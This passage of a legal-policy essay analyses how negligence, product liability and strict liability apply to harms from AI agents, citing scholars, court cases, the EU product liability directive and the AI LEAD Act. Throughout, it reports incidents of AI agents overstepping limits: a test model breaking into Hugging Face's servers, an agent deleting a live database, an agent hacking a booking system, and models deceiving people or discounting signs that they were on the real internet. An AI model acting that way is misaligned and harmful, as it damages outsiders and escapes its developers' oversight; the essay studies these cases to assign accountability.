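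This is persuasive for chatbots that answer the public's questions, but less so for a research prototype that nobody outside OpenAI was using. The July test had some wider value because other people benefit from knowing how well AI models can hack, but better isolation or monitoring would have reduced that benefit very little.

The third part of the argument is about AI agents that nobody knows how to make safe. Weil believes negligence law can't deal with them, because a court can't identify a reasonable precaution if none exists. Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead at all can be negligent. A Pennsylvania court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to take. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said people shouldn't play cricket on a ground where they can't do so without substantial risk. Ramakrishnan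 adds that he found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Instead, developers say they took reasonable precautions, perhaps because a jury would punish a company that admitted releasing something it couldn't control.

He is right that the law allows this, but it will be easier to use against some decisions than others. A jury might well condemn a company for releasing a model that it knew would sometimes steal, but would probably hesitate to say that nobody should test whether models can hack. Courts have also sometimes refused to let juries decide whether a company should have made a product at all.

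### When careful companies still cause harm

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders. The problem is in one sense old. Careful drivers sometimes kill people, and negligence law leaves that loss with the victim or the victim's insurer. In the earlier example, a developer that correctly judged the risk to be 0.1% could skip the extra isolation, and if the test escaped, other people would bear $300 million of damage.

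Ramakrishnan's reply to Weil doesn't cover this case, since going ahead was reasonable. The case matters for control as well as for fairness. A court usually compares what a company did with the precautions available at the time, so a company that already uses them all has little to gain in court from inventing a better one. Yet safety researchers say that better ways of predicting and observing AI agents are missing.

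Herbosch (2025), a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, thinks in *Liability for AI Agents* that scholars exaggerate how different AI is from older technology. Courts have handled uncertain causes before, and Herbosch sees no need for a new body of tort law, even though the people who make or use an AI agent don't entirely fix its behaviour in advance. Herbosch does see difficulties with very complex and opaque systems and with those whose benefits go largely to outsiders, and recommends adjusting the existing rules for them.

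On causation, Herbosch mainly compares AI cases to medical malpractice. When a doctor misses a diagnosis, the patient might have died anyway, so courts in some American states compensate the patient for the lost chance of recovery. Suppose proper monitoring of an AI agent would have had a 40% chance of stopping an intrusion. The ordinary rule gives the victim nothing, because the intrusion would probably have happened anyway, but the victim would get 40% of its losses under the lost-chance rule. Courts have mostly kept this rule to medical cases, so a victim of an AI agent would have to persuade them to extend it.

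The comparison works for causation but less well for foresight. Doctors have treated thousands of similar patients, so an expert can say how often a treatment helps. A developer testing a new model may have no comparable record, and the model may behave differently from the last one. Herbosch also limits the analysis to "weak" AI, which performs specific, targeted tasks, a description that poorly fits the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

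Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, doubt that any single standard suits every AI harm. Depending on the setting, they would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation. This approach fits the variety of the 2026 incidents better than a general rule, but companies would find it harder to know in advance which standard applied to them.

### Two reforms

Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence law needs changes to deal with AI agents. He calls its failure to compensate some obvious victims the "remedial black-hole problem". For example, an AI sales agent might defraud a customer because its developer was careless. The customer could sue a human seller for fraud, but the AI agent isn't a legal person, and the developer ordinarily has no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss.

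He proposes a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to create and release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. He rejects a broader duty to avoid causing financial or emotional harm. Under a duty to avoid emotional harm, for example, users might sue a company for retiring a chatbot they had grown attached to.

He gives several reasons why judges could adopt the narrower duty without waiting for legislators. Developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have held back from regulating partly because of those promises. Courts have created new torts before, such as those protecting privacy, when the law lagged behind what most people thought was right. A developer also has a closer connection to its AI agent's misconduct than a teacher has to a former pupil's crimes, because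 the developer made the agent and shaped its tendencies.

The nearest precedent is a 2023 case in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who had defrauded an outsider. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known that the employee might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers are in a similar position because tests have already shown models deceiving people.

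The new duty would help Hugging Face a great deal, since breaking into a company's servers is a crime when a human does it. OpenAI could object that it never released the prototype, because Ramakrishnan usually describes the duty as applying to AI agents that a company releases. But he also wants negligence to cover internal testing, and it would be odd to protect people from an agent that a company chose to release but not from one that got out by accident.

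Ramakrishnan's second reform would make carelessness easier to prove. In some accidents, the event itself is good evidence that someone was careless. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury can infer negligence without hearing how the staff stacked the barrels. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule, a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", for AI models that behave in a clearly flawed way. The plaintiff would prove what the model did and could then take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. In a stricter version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

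A malfunction might mean conduct that would be seriously unlawful if a human did it, or that violates a clear public expectation of safety. The older version of *res ipsa loquitur* applied when the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks control is a poor test here because it does little to distinguish careless developers from careful ones. He prefers the modern version, in which the court considers whether accidents of this type usually result from negligence.

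That question is difficult to answer for AI agents because there isn't yet a long enough record to say what usually causes one to break into a system. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all had models take unauthorised actions on other people's systems in 2026. The inference of carelessness is sound if all three were careless, but much weaker if careful testers have such accidents too.

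Still, the proposal would help victims who cannot easily prove carelessness in court. Proving it may require an expert who understands how leading developers build and test their models, and many such experts work for those companies, used to work for them or depend on them for access to models. A small business whose booking system an AI agent had hacked would struggle to find and pay one. Hugging Face needs the rule less because OpenAI has published so much about what went wrong.

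### Settling it by contract

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, wants tort law to do much less. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he argues that American judges and scholars made a disastrous mistake in the mid-20th century when they expanded liability to make products safer. He says this led vaccine makers to leave the market, doctors to order needless tests to protect themselves, and malpractice insurance premiums to rise by 30% a year for a time. He gives little evidence that liability caused all this, and admits that no one can say how many lives the system saved. He mainly objects to strict liability and is more open to negligence.

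Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* proposes an alternative in which a business that wants to use an AI agent would agree with the AI company in advance on who pays for foreseeable harm. AI systems representing each side could quickly negotiate terms for each business, so a florist might get more generous cover than a hospital. Legislators could set minimum terms, and AI companies would have to publish basic information about their models' reliability and security. In exchange, the companies would get protection from tort claims.

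This could work well for a dispute like the one at PocketOS. A company that lets an AI agent near its live database could bargain over who pays if the agent deletes it, and the company might learn something about the risk from the price. Both sides would need a rough idea of what the agent might do, so bargaining depends on foresight as much as negligence law does.

Hugging Face had no chance to bargain over OpenAI's test. One of Ball's readers objects in the comments on Hyperdimensional that if a careless developer injures a bystander, one of them has to bear the loss, and the developer is more to blame and better able to prevent it. Ball answers that contracts can provide for some harm to outsiders, that safety advocates concentrate too much on bystanders, and that the cases contracts can't handle are probably rare. Most of the known incidents of 2026 involved outsiders with no say in the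 matter, but such incidents are also the most likely to make the news, so they don't show that Ball is wrong about what is typical.

Ball concedes that contracts wouldn't deal with catastrophes. He also offers a compromise in which companies, or a standards body, would write best practices, and any company that followed them would be safe from lawsuits. The same reader objects that this would let an industry decide how careful it has to be. Under present law, following industry practice is good evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find the practice inadequate. Judge Hand similarly held tugboat owners liable in 1932 for not having working radios, even though most of the industry didn't yet carry them. An AI industry that generally left its hacking tests unmonitored would have been safe from lawsuits under rules it wrote for itself in June 2026.

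A deeper disagreement is about whether lawsuits change companies' behaviour. Ball says that a wide empirical literature casts serious doubt on whether they do, particularly for rare disasters that managers tend to put out of their minds. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational damage from a lawsuit deters companies more than the financial cost does. Both claims could be true, and if so, a lawsuit that exposes what happened inside a company may do more for safety than a larger payment in a confidential settlement.

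### Liability and the incentive not to know

A developer that investigates its model's dangers may create evidence against itself. A report that a model tends to attack outside systems shows that the developer could foresee an attack. It also raises the probability of harm in Hand's formula, and so the care a court will expect. If the developer goes ahead anyway, the report may also support punitive damages, which courts can award for reckless indifference to other people's safety. Ramakrishnan therefore warns that liability can discourage developers from looking for risks and from telling anyone what they find.

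In principle, courts hold a company responsible for what it should have known. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its test carries a 1% risk of a $300 million loss, and otherwise sees no real danger. The overall risk is 0.2%, so the expected loss is $600,000 and the developer needn't spend $2 million on isolation. But a $100,000 study would show whether the test carries the 1% risk. One time in five, the study would lead the developer to spend $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $3 million, a net saving of $1 million. The study is therefore worth $200,000 on average, which is more than it costs, so a reasonable company would pay for it.

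If a company tests an AI agent without first studying the risk of escape, and the agent escapes and harms someone, the victim has to prove what the study would have found. A company that thinks only about its legal exposure may therefore prefer not to do the study. It may also prefer to keep fewer logs, since a plaintiff's lawyer can ask to see them. So the threat of a lawsuit could weaken a company's ability to foresee and observe what its AI agents do, even as it gives the company a reason to isolate them better.

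Ramakrishnan's evidence for this comes mostly from toxic substances, where scholars have argued for decades that manufacturers do better in court by not studying whether their products cause disease. He thinks the problem could be worse for AI, because regulators can force chemical and car makers to do testing or reporting that isn't yet required of AI developers. Lawsuits also uncover information, though usually after the harm. He cites a 2016 study that found private lawyers' investigations helped start some American car recalls.

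Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their own incidents even though doing so gave possible plaintiffs useful evidence, which doesn't fit the bleakest version of this theory. But the press and several state attorneys general were already interested or soon would be, and the companies may have cared more about their reputations than about the risk of a lawsuit. Their disclosures are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do with a worrying result that nobody else was likely to discover.

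Aviation and medicine have tried to protect people who report problems. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. Reports of accidents and crimes aren't protected. Plaintiffs suing for damages can't use the official accident investigators' conclusions as evidence. A 2005 federal law keeps many of the safety reports that hospitals share with specialist organisations out of court.

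The University of Michigan's hospitals went further in the early 2000s, telling patients about errors and offering compensation when care had been inadequate. Claims and lawsuits fell afterwards. There was no comparison group, and malpractice claims may have been falling anyway, but the result counts against the assumption that admitting mistakes must lead to more lawsuits. Hugging Face, with its own lawyers and engineers, might be harder to satisfy than individual patients, who may mostly want an explanation and a fair offer.

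A similar privilege for AI safety tests would let developers investigate more freely, but it would hide some of the best evidence from victims. Combining it with Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine could reduce that problem, because a victim who can reach a jury by proving what the AI agent did has less need for the developer's internal reports. Under the tougher version of the doctrine, the developer must prove that it was careful, which would be hard for a company that had kept no records. This would partly reverse the incentive to avoid keeping records, although the fear of punitive damages would remain.

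Legislators could also require developers to investigate and document risks, or tell courts to treat such work as evidence of reasonable care, as van der Merwe and colleagues suggest. Ramakrishnan considers extra damages for a developer that failed to discover and disclose a harmful incident, or that didn't hire independent investigators. The developer's directors might have to pay personally after a catastrophe. California and New York already require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report certain incidents. A jury can compare a published plan with what the company did, which helps victims but may also tempt companies to promise as little as possible.

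Fully shielding companies from liability if they meet official standards would do more to reduce their fear of learning about risks. But Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that it would also remove companies' reason to exceed the standards, at a time when nobody knows what good standards look like.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to the damages rules can cancel developers' incentive not to know their models' risks. He wants a law that requires developers to investigate those risks and gives independent people the power to check, before anyone is hurt, that they have done so. Ball, who distrusts lawsuits, partly agrees. In 2025 he and Ramakrishnan wrote that reducing uncertainty about the risks of the most advanced AI was one of the main tasks of regulation, and arguably the most important one for now.

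## Defective products

In a product liability case, the plaintiff has to show that what a company sold was defective, rather than that the company acted carelessly, as in a negligence case. This should help victims of AI agents somewhat, because they can often show what the agent did but seldom know what happened inside the company. The advantage is limited because American courts judge a product's design much as they judge carelessness, and because they normally expect somebody to have sold or distributed the product.

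### Two tests of design

American law recognises three kinds of defect. A bottle with a hairline crack has a manufacturing defect, because it differs from the bottle its maker meant to produce. A car has a design defect if every car of that model is prone to catch fire in a minor collision. A medicine has a warning defect if its label leaves out a dangerous interaction.

All copies of an AI model are identical, so complaints about its behaviour are mostly complaints about design. Courts have two main ways of judging a design. One is the risk-utility test, which compares the design's dangers with its benefits. The dispute usually centres on whether there was a safer, feasible alternative. Under California's jury instruction, quoted by Ramakrishnan, once the plaintiff has proved that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its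 risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture, and what disadvantages that design would have had. This is close to Judge Hand's comparison of burden and risk, though California puts the burden of proof on the maker.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. For example, consumers know without an engineer's help that a new ladder shouldn't collapse. California lets plaintiffs use either test, but its courts reserve the consumer-expectations test for products that people know well enough to have firm expectations about.

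The risk-utility test assumes that an engineer chose one design and could have chosen another, that the plaintiff can say what is wrong with the design, and that the design stays the same long enough for a jury to examine it. Under the consumer-expectations test, nobody has to locate the flaw, but consumers must have a reasonably clear idea of how the product should behave.

### Behaviour that nobody designed

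Suppose a company sells an AI agent that looks for security holes in its customers' own software. The model tends to explain away evidence that it is on the real internet, as Anthropic found its own models did. In one task in 100,000, the agent attacks a stranger's server. No engineer wrote this behaviour. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, by automated trial and error, and Ramakrishnan says developers discover the weights rather than design them.

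The company could easily miss the problem. If an attack occurred in one of every 100,000 tasks on average, the company would have about a 90% chance of seeing none in 10,000 trial tasks before the launch. If customers then gave the agent a million tasks a day, there would be about ten attacks daily. The company would need roughly 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack, assuming the trials resemble what customers do.

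The victim would struggle to show that different training would have been a safer alternative, since nobody could say with confidence how the retrained model would have behaved. But the product's design includes more than the model. Ramakrishnan accepts that it includes the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and the same should go for filters and permissions. The company could have restricted the agent to a list of addresses belonging to the customer. This would cost little and work regardless of the model's assumptions about the internet, so this victim would have a good case. The risk-utility test is therefore more useful when a product lacks a restriction than when its model has a bad tendency. As a result, a company that wants to avoid liability has more reason to restrict its AI agents than to find out why they misbehave.

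Ramakrishnan thinks the test works poorly when the real complaint is about inadequate testing, or about employees who failed to notice that someone was misusing the model. These are faults in procedure, and asking a jury about "an alternative design" is a confusing way to raise them. Catherine Sharkey, probably the most prominent academic defender of product liability for AI, argues that a plaintiff can cite the developer's choices about training data and testing to support a product claim. Ramakrishnan agrees but thinks the emphasis on design will distort judgments of how much those choices matter.

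He gives the example of a developer whose internal model monitors its public models for misuse but misses a cyberattack. Whether the victim has a product claim depends on whether the internal model is part of the product the developer sold. That may depend on how the developer has connected its computers, which has nothing to do with how well it was monitoring for misuse.

A plaintiff who fails to prove a design defect may also lose a negligence claim. In a 1998 case about a Chevrolet Blazer, a California court held that General Motors could not have been negligent in designing a car whose design wasn't defective.

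The consumer-expectations test works better for learned behaviour, because any customer would expect a security tool not to attack strangers. But the test depends on what customers expect, and the person harmed may not be a customer. The AI agent that allegedly hacked a booking system to get an Australian into a fitness class did what its user wanted, and the person who lost a place had no expectations about it. California has let bystanders bring product claims since 1969, but courts may still apply the consumer's standard to them. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertiliser maker by someone injured after a third party had turned the fertiliser into a weapon. The plaintiff couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

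A victim could instead argue that the model has a manufacturing defect because it departs from its developer's published account of how it should behave. The victim would then not have to look for an alternative design. But this argument would stretch the idea of a manufacturing defect a long way, since every copy of the model would have the same defect.

### Chatbots in court

All this assumes that an AI system is a product, which American courts have not settled. In the leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had had long conversations with a chatbot, killed himself. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the product liability claims and held that the chatbot was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

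The judge didn't decide whether the chatbot was defective, because judges at that stage assume that the plaintiff's account of the facts is true. In January 2026 Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, which left the holding as one trial judge's opinion.

Courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023 a federal judge in California treated some features of social media platforms as products, while a California state judge held that the platforms are not products but let negligence claims against them continue.

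Families have also sued OpenAI. *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, both filed in 2025, concern suicides. A suit filed that December alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of a man who then killed his mother. In *Raine*, OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps to make it safe. That is a natural defence to negligence and fairly relevant to the risk-utility test, but it is largely irrelevant to the consumer-expectations test.

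These cases are a limited guide to AI agents. They involve a chatbot that a company offered to the public and a death, which is the sort of harm product liability was always meant to cover. In one respect, product liability is easier to apply to AI agents, because running code on someone else's server looks much less like expression than a conversation does.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles that software is a product and replaces product liability rules from 1985. After a correction in May 2026, it applies to products that companies market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules, but if an update or an AI system's continued learning substantially modifies one of them, the directive's recitals treat the result as newly marketed. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles,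 and they guide judges but don't bind them as the articles do.

The directive covers software whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, but not free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially. The recitals treat AI developers as manufacturers. They also exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, which may lead to arguments about chatbots' answers similar to the one over expression in *Garcia*.

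A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the recitals, the relevant expectations are those of the public at large, so a bystander's claim doesn't depend on what a customer would expect. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. The recitals add that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. A claimant harmed by learned behaviour can therefore object to the decision to sell an unpredictable product, without showing that anyone designed the particular act.

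The directive also covers some defects that arise after a product goes on the market. A manufacturer can ordinarily escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after that point, but not if it comes from software within the manufacturer's control or from a missing update needed for safety. The manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. An AI company that hosts its own model can therefore be liable for a fault that an update introduces a year after launch.

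This gives companies a reason to keep repairing what they have sold, but it could also reward them for giving up control. A company that sells a model for customers to run themselves, and cannot update it afterwards, has a better chance of blaming any harm on later events. Ramakrishnan describes a similar incentive in American law. A developer that hosts its model and keeps logs is easier to sue over a cyberattack, because the victim can more easily prove which model the attacker used than if the attacker had downloaded a copy.

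If a company builds a product on another developer's model and the model is defective, the victim can claim the whole loss from either the company or the developer. A company that substantially modifies a model outside the original developer's control and then markets it also becomes a manufacturer. No contract can limit a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so Dean Ball's plan to negotiate liability in advance would be hard to carry out in Europe.

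### Evidence and undiscoverable risks

Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the European Union's directive makes this easier. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. According to the directive's recitals, this evidence can include documents that the defendant has to compile for the case. Courts must also presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove.

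| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary or foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
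| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut all these presumptions. The rule about obvious malfunctions resembles the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan wants for negligence. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle, and an AI agent that deletes a database against its written instructions may be nearly as clear a case. For less obvious faults, the recitals mention machine learning as a source of complexity and say that a claimant need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make the causal link hard to prove.

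The recitals would presume a product defective if it lacks legally required logging. This is one of the few places where product law encourages companies to make their AI agents observable, and it applies only when another law requires the logs.

A manufacturer can use the development risk defence if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The recitals define that state as the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the company knew, over the whole period in which the company controlled the product. A company therefore gains nothing under this rule by refusing to look for problems. In the earlier example, 300,000 trials would probably have revealed the attacks, so the company would struggle to show that they were undiscoverable.

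The defence is stronger if an AI agent misbehaves only in circumstances that nobody had thought to test. A company could then argue that the defect was undiscoverable, and the claimant could reply that the defect was the model's general unpredictability, which everyone knew about. The recital on unexpected behaviour supports the claimant, but the defence is in the binding text, and judges will have to reconcile them. National governments may keep existing laws that remove the defence, and may remove it for particular product categories if they can justify it in the public interest.

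Only individuals can claim for their own losses under the directive. They can claim for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property unless they use it exclusively for work. They can also claim for the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy are not enough by themselves. If an AI agent wiped someone's family photographs, that person could claim the cost of recovering them, but PocketOS could not claim for its live database because it is a company.

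The member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third had published draft bills. Germany's parliament passed its law in the week of 8 October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Claimants generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline they have to rely on the old national law, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as they can.

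### Products that nobody sold

Hugging Face would have serious trouble with a product claim in either place. In the United States, the main obstacle is that OpenAI never sold or distributed the research prototype that did most of the damage. Ramakrishnan considers this a basic limit of product liability. He imagines a developer that uses an unreleased model to promote its other chatbots on message boards, where the model encourages a man's delusions about his brother until the man attacks the brother. The brother has no product claim, although he might well have a negligence claim.

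The same limit applies if a thief steals a model that its developer stored carelessly, or if a developer gives an outside organisation access only for testing. If Anthropic supplied Claude Mythos 5 to the UK AI Security Institute on that basis, the limit would apply to anyone harmed in the institute's test. A company may well have less experience of controlling a model before release than after it, so product law is weakest at a stage where safety researchers see some of the most serious risks.

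OpenAI did sell the other model in the intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Hugging Face could argue that the public version had the same defect as the version that attacked Hugging Face. But the version in the test ran without the public version's safeguards, which OpenAI found can make such attacks much rarer. Those safeguards are part of the product, so OpenAI could argue that it had never sold the version used in the attack.

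Judges could extend the law, as they did when they applied it to companies that rent goods out. Ramakrishnan objects that those companies still distributed goods commercially, and that dropping the requirement of commercial distribution would have awkward results. Because everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects, a hobbyist who built a free app on a defective open model might then be liable for injuries that only the model's developer could have prevented.

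Even if a court did stretch the law, a product claim would fit the facts poorly. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, so a design that made the prototype unable to hack would have defeated the test's purpose. The best criticisms of OpenAI are that it didn't monitor the evaluations and didn't stop them on 27 June, and negligence law can deal with those failures more directly.

The European directive comes closer to covering internal use. It counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, and a product that was never marketed can be covered when a company first uses it commercially in the Union. The recitals give lifts and machinery as examples. An AI company that used an unreleased model in a European office could well be covered, though it might argue that a safety test isn't commercial use. If OpenAI ran the July test outside the Union, the provision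 wouldn't apply. Hugging Face could not claim anyway, because it is a company. A private user whose data the AI agents had only copied could not claim either, since the recitals distinguish leaking data from destroying it.

### Proposals to close the gap

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. Businesses as well as individuals could have used it, so it would have been more relevant to Hugging Face than the product directive is. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify European law.

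The incidents of 2026 revived the argument. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that socialist and green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in an October debate. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted them to cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, answered that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, already provides a full rulebook. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, argued for new rules. He reported that several members, including van Sparrentak, believed the incidents had exposed gaps in the protection of European businesses when large AI companies run harmful experiments. The AI Act lets regulators question and fine those companies, but a fine doesn't compensate a business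 whose servers an AI agent has broken into.

In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* in September 2025. The bill would class AI systems as products and let people bring product claims in federal court. States could keep stronger protections. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, whoever deployed the system could have to pay instead, which would give businesses a reason to choose carefully whose models they use.

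Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that plaintiffs could try to prove their case by pointing to a reasonable alternative design or by arguing that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill leaves undefined. A court could also infer a defect, without proof of the specific fault, from an incident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, provided the incident wasn't solely the result of other causes. Claims over an unreasonably dangerous or defective system could succeed even if the developer had taken "all possible care". If nobody can explain an AI agent's bad behaviour, these last two provisions would help a victim far more than trying to identify an alternative design.

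The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who designs or owns an AI system for their own commercial use, which might cover internal deployment. The bill would also apply to new lawsuits over harm that happened before it became law. Someone could therefore conceivably sue over the July intrusion, but Hugging Face might not be able to. The section on developers refers to harm to a "business or consumer", but the section on enforcement allows suits by the federal attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Unless "individual" includes a company, Hugging Face would have to persuade an attorney general to sue.

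The bill was still in committee in late June 2026, according to BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025). Like the AI Kill Switch Act, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends. Leake Andersson doubted that the administration would support it, because President Trump had signed an order in December 2025 calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent's remarks in September 2026 make support more plausible, although he was defending existing law, which the AI LEAD Act would change.

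## Strict liability and harms too large to pay for

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful and its product was well designed. Negligence and product liability mostly leave that loss with the victim. Under strict liability, the developer that reasonably skipped $2 million of extra isolation because the risk of an escape was only 0.1% would owe the full $300 million if an escape happened.

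The developer would probably still skip the isolation, because it costs $2 million and would avoid an expected loss of only $300,000. But it would now have a financial incentive to invent a cheaper way to isolate its tests, or to run fewer of them. Economists usually defend strict liability on these grounds.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Apart from cases involving some defective products and wild animals, American courts mostly reserve strict liability for "abnormally dangerous activities" such as blasting. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) defines these as unusual activities that carry a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care.

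Judges deciding whether strict liability applies to an activity often turn to the Restatements, summaries of American law by a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Second Restatement lists six factors to weigh, including how bad the harm could be, whether reasonable care would remove the risk, and how common the activity is. The Third Restatement has a stricter test, under which the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful, and must not be in common use.

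A court can reject strict liability because care would have prevented the harm. In 1990 a federal appeals court in Chicago refused to hold a chemical company strictly liable after a railway tank car leaked a toxic, flammable liquid near the city. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that careful maintenance would have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it.

When care can't remove a risk, people can reduce it further only by doing less of the activity, and negligence law rarely gives them a reason to do that. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury find the detour negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would have to decide whether the view was worth the added risk.

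An AI developer makes a similar choice when it decides how many tests to run. Suppose one more hacking test is worth $20,000 to the developer but would cause $30,000 in expected harm to outsiders, even with every reasonable precaution. A developer liable only for negligence will run the test, but a strictly liable one won't. Courts can sometimes find that doing something was negligent however carefully it was done, but it is hard to imagine a jury deciding that a company should have run 40 tests rather than 50.

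### Does advanced AI qualify?

Gabriel Weil wants courts to treat work on the most advanced AI models as abnormally dangerous. He argues that these models can fail in ways that current science can't predict or prevent, so the work remains dangerous no matter how careful the developer is.

The Hugging Face intrusion supports Weil's argument less than it seems to. OpenAI could have monitored the test or stopped it on 27 June, so a judge who followed Posner would say that ordinary care could have prevented the harm and that Hugging Face should sue in negligence. The Third Restatement's rule also covers only physical harm, which includes damage to property but probably not most of what Hugging Face lost. Weil's argument better fits an accident that has not happened yet, in which a developer takes every known precaution and its AI agent still escapes.

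Ramakrishnan sees other legal obstacles. Courts have applied strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to people who use dangerous things, but have generally refused to apply it to those who sell them. Selling guns, for example, doesn't count as abnormally dangerous, because the danger comes from misuse. This distinction would protect a developer whose customer uses a model for a cyberattack. It would give much less protection to a developer that runs a hacking test itself, since the developer is then the user.

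He also expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, including foreign ones, which would make it harder to call the activity uncommon. But a court could reasonably distinguish using AI, which is common, from training the most powerful models, which only a few companies can afford.

Legislators could ignore these obstacles, so Ramakrishnan also asks whether the rule would be a good one. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Under a completely general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay, which he thinks virtually no court would accept. In another example, a university carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient suffers. If the developer had to pay, it might stop sharing its models with universities.

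Weil's proposal is narrower than that. As with wild animals, strict liability for a dangerous activity normally covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. An advanced model might be abnormally dangerous because it can design a new pathogen, but not because it can teach programming.

Ramakrishnan replies that nobody can say where the abnormal capabilities begin. Attacking a power grid without human help presumably counts as one. It is less clear whether finding flaws in sophisticated code does, or finding flaws only in simple code. The last two differ in how much harm they are likely to do, which a court would have to judge under a negligence rule anyway. He is right that any line would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is a speed limit. His objection is stronger if judges draw the line after an accident than if legislators publish it beforehand.

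His concern about benefits is harder to answer. If hacking models become common, releasing one freely might help defenders more than attackers. A strictly liable developer would pay for the extra attacks and receive little of the benefit to defenders. An English judge took the opposing view in an 1880 case about a traction engine whose sparks had set fire to a haystack. He said that a machine whose earnings couldn't cover its damage was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". That rule works well when a machine's owner collects most of its benefits, but it is a bad way to judge a free tool that protects thousands of strangers.

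Strict liability could also reduce what people learn from an accident, because a plaintiff who doesn't have to prove carelessness has less reason to search the company's records and publicise what went wrong. Ramakrishnan mentions this point but doesn't rely on it. The families suing OpenAI over suicides have alleged that the company compressed months of safety testing into a week, and even under strict liability, plaintiffs will keep looking for such evidence as long as it can win them punitive damages.

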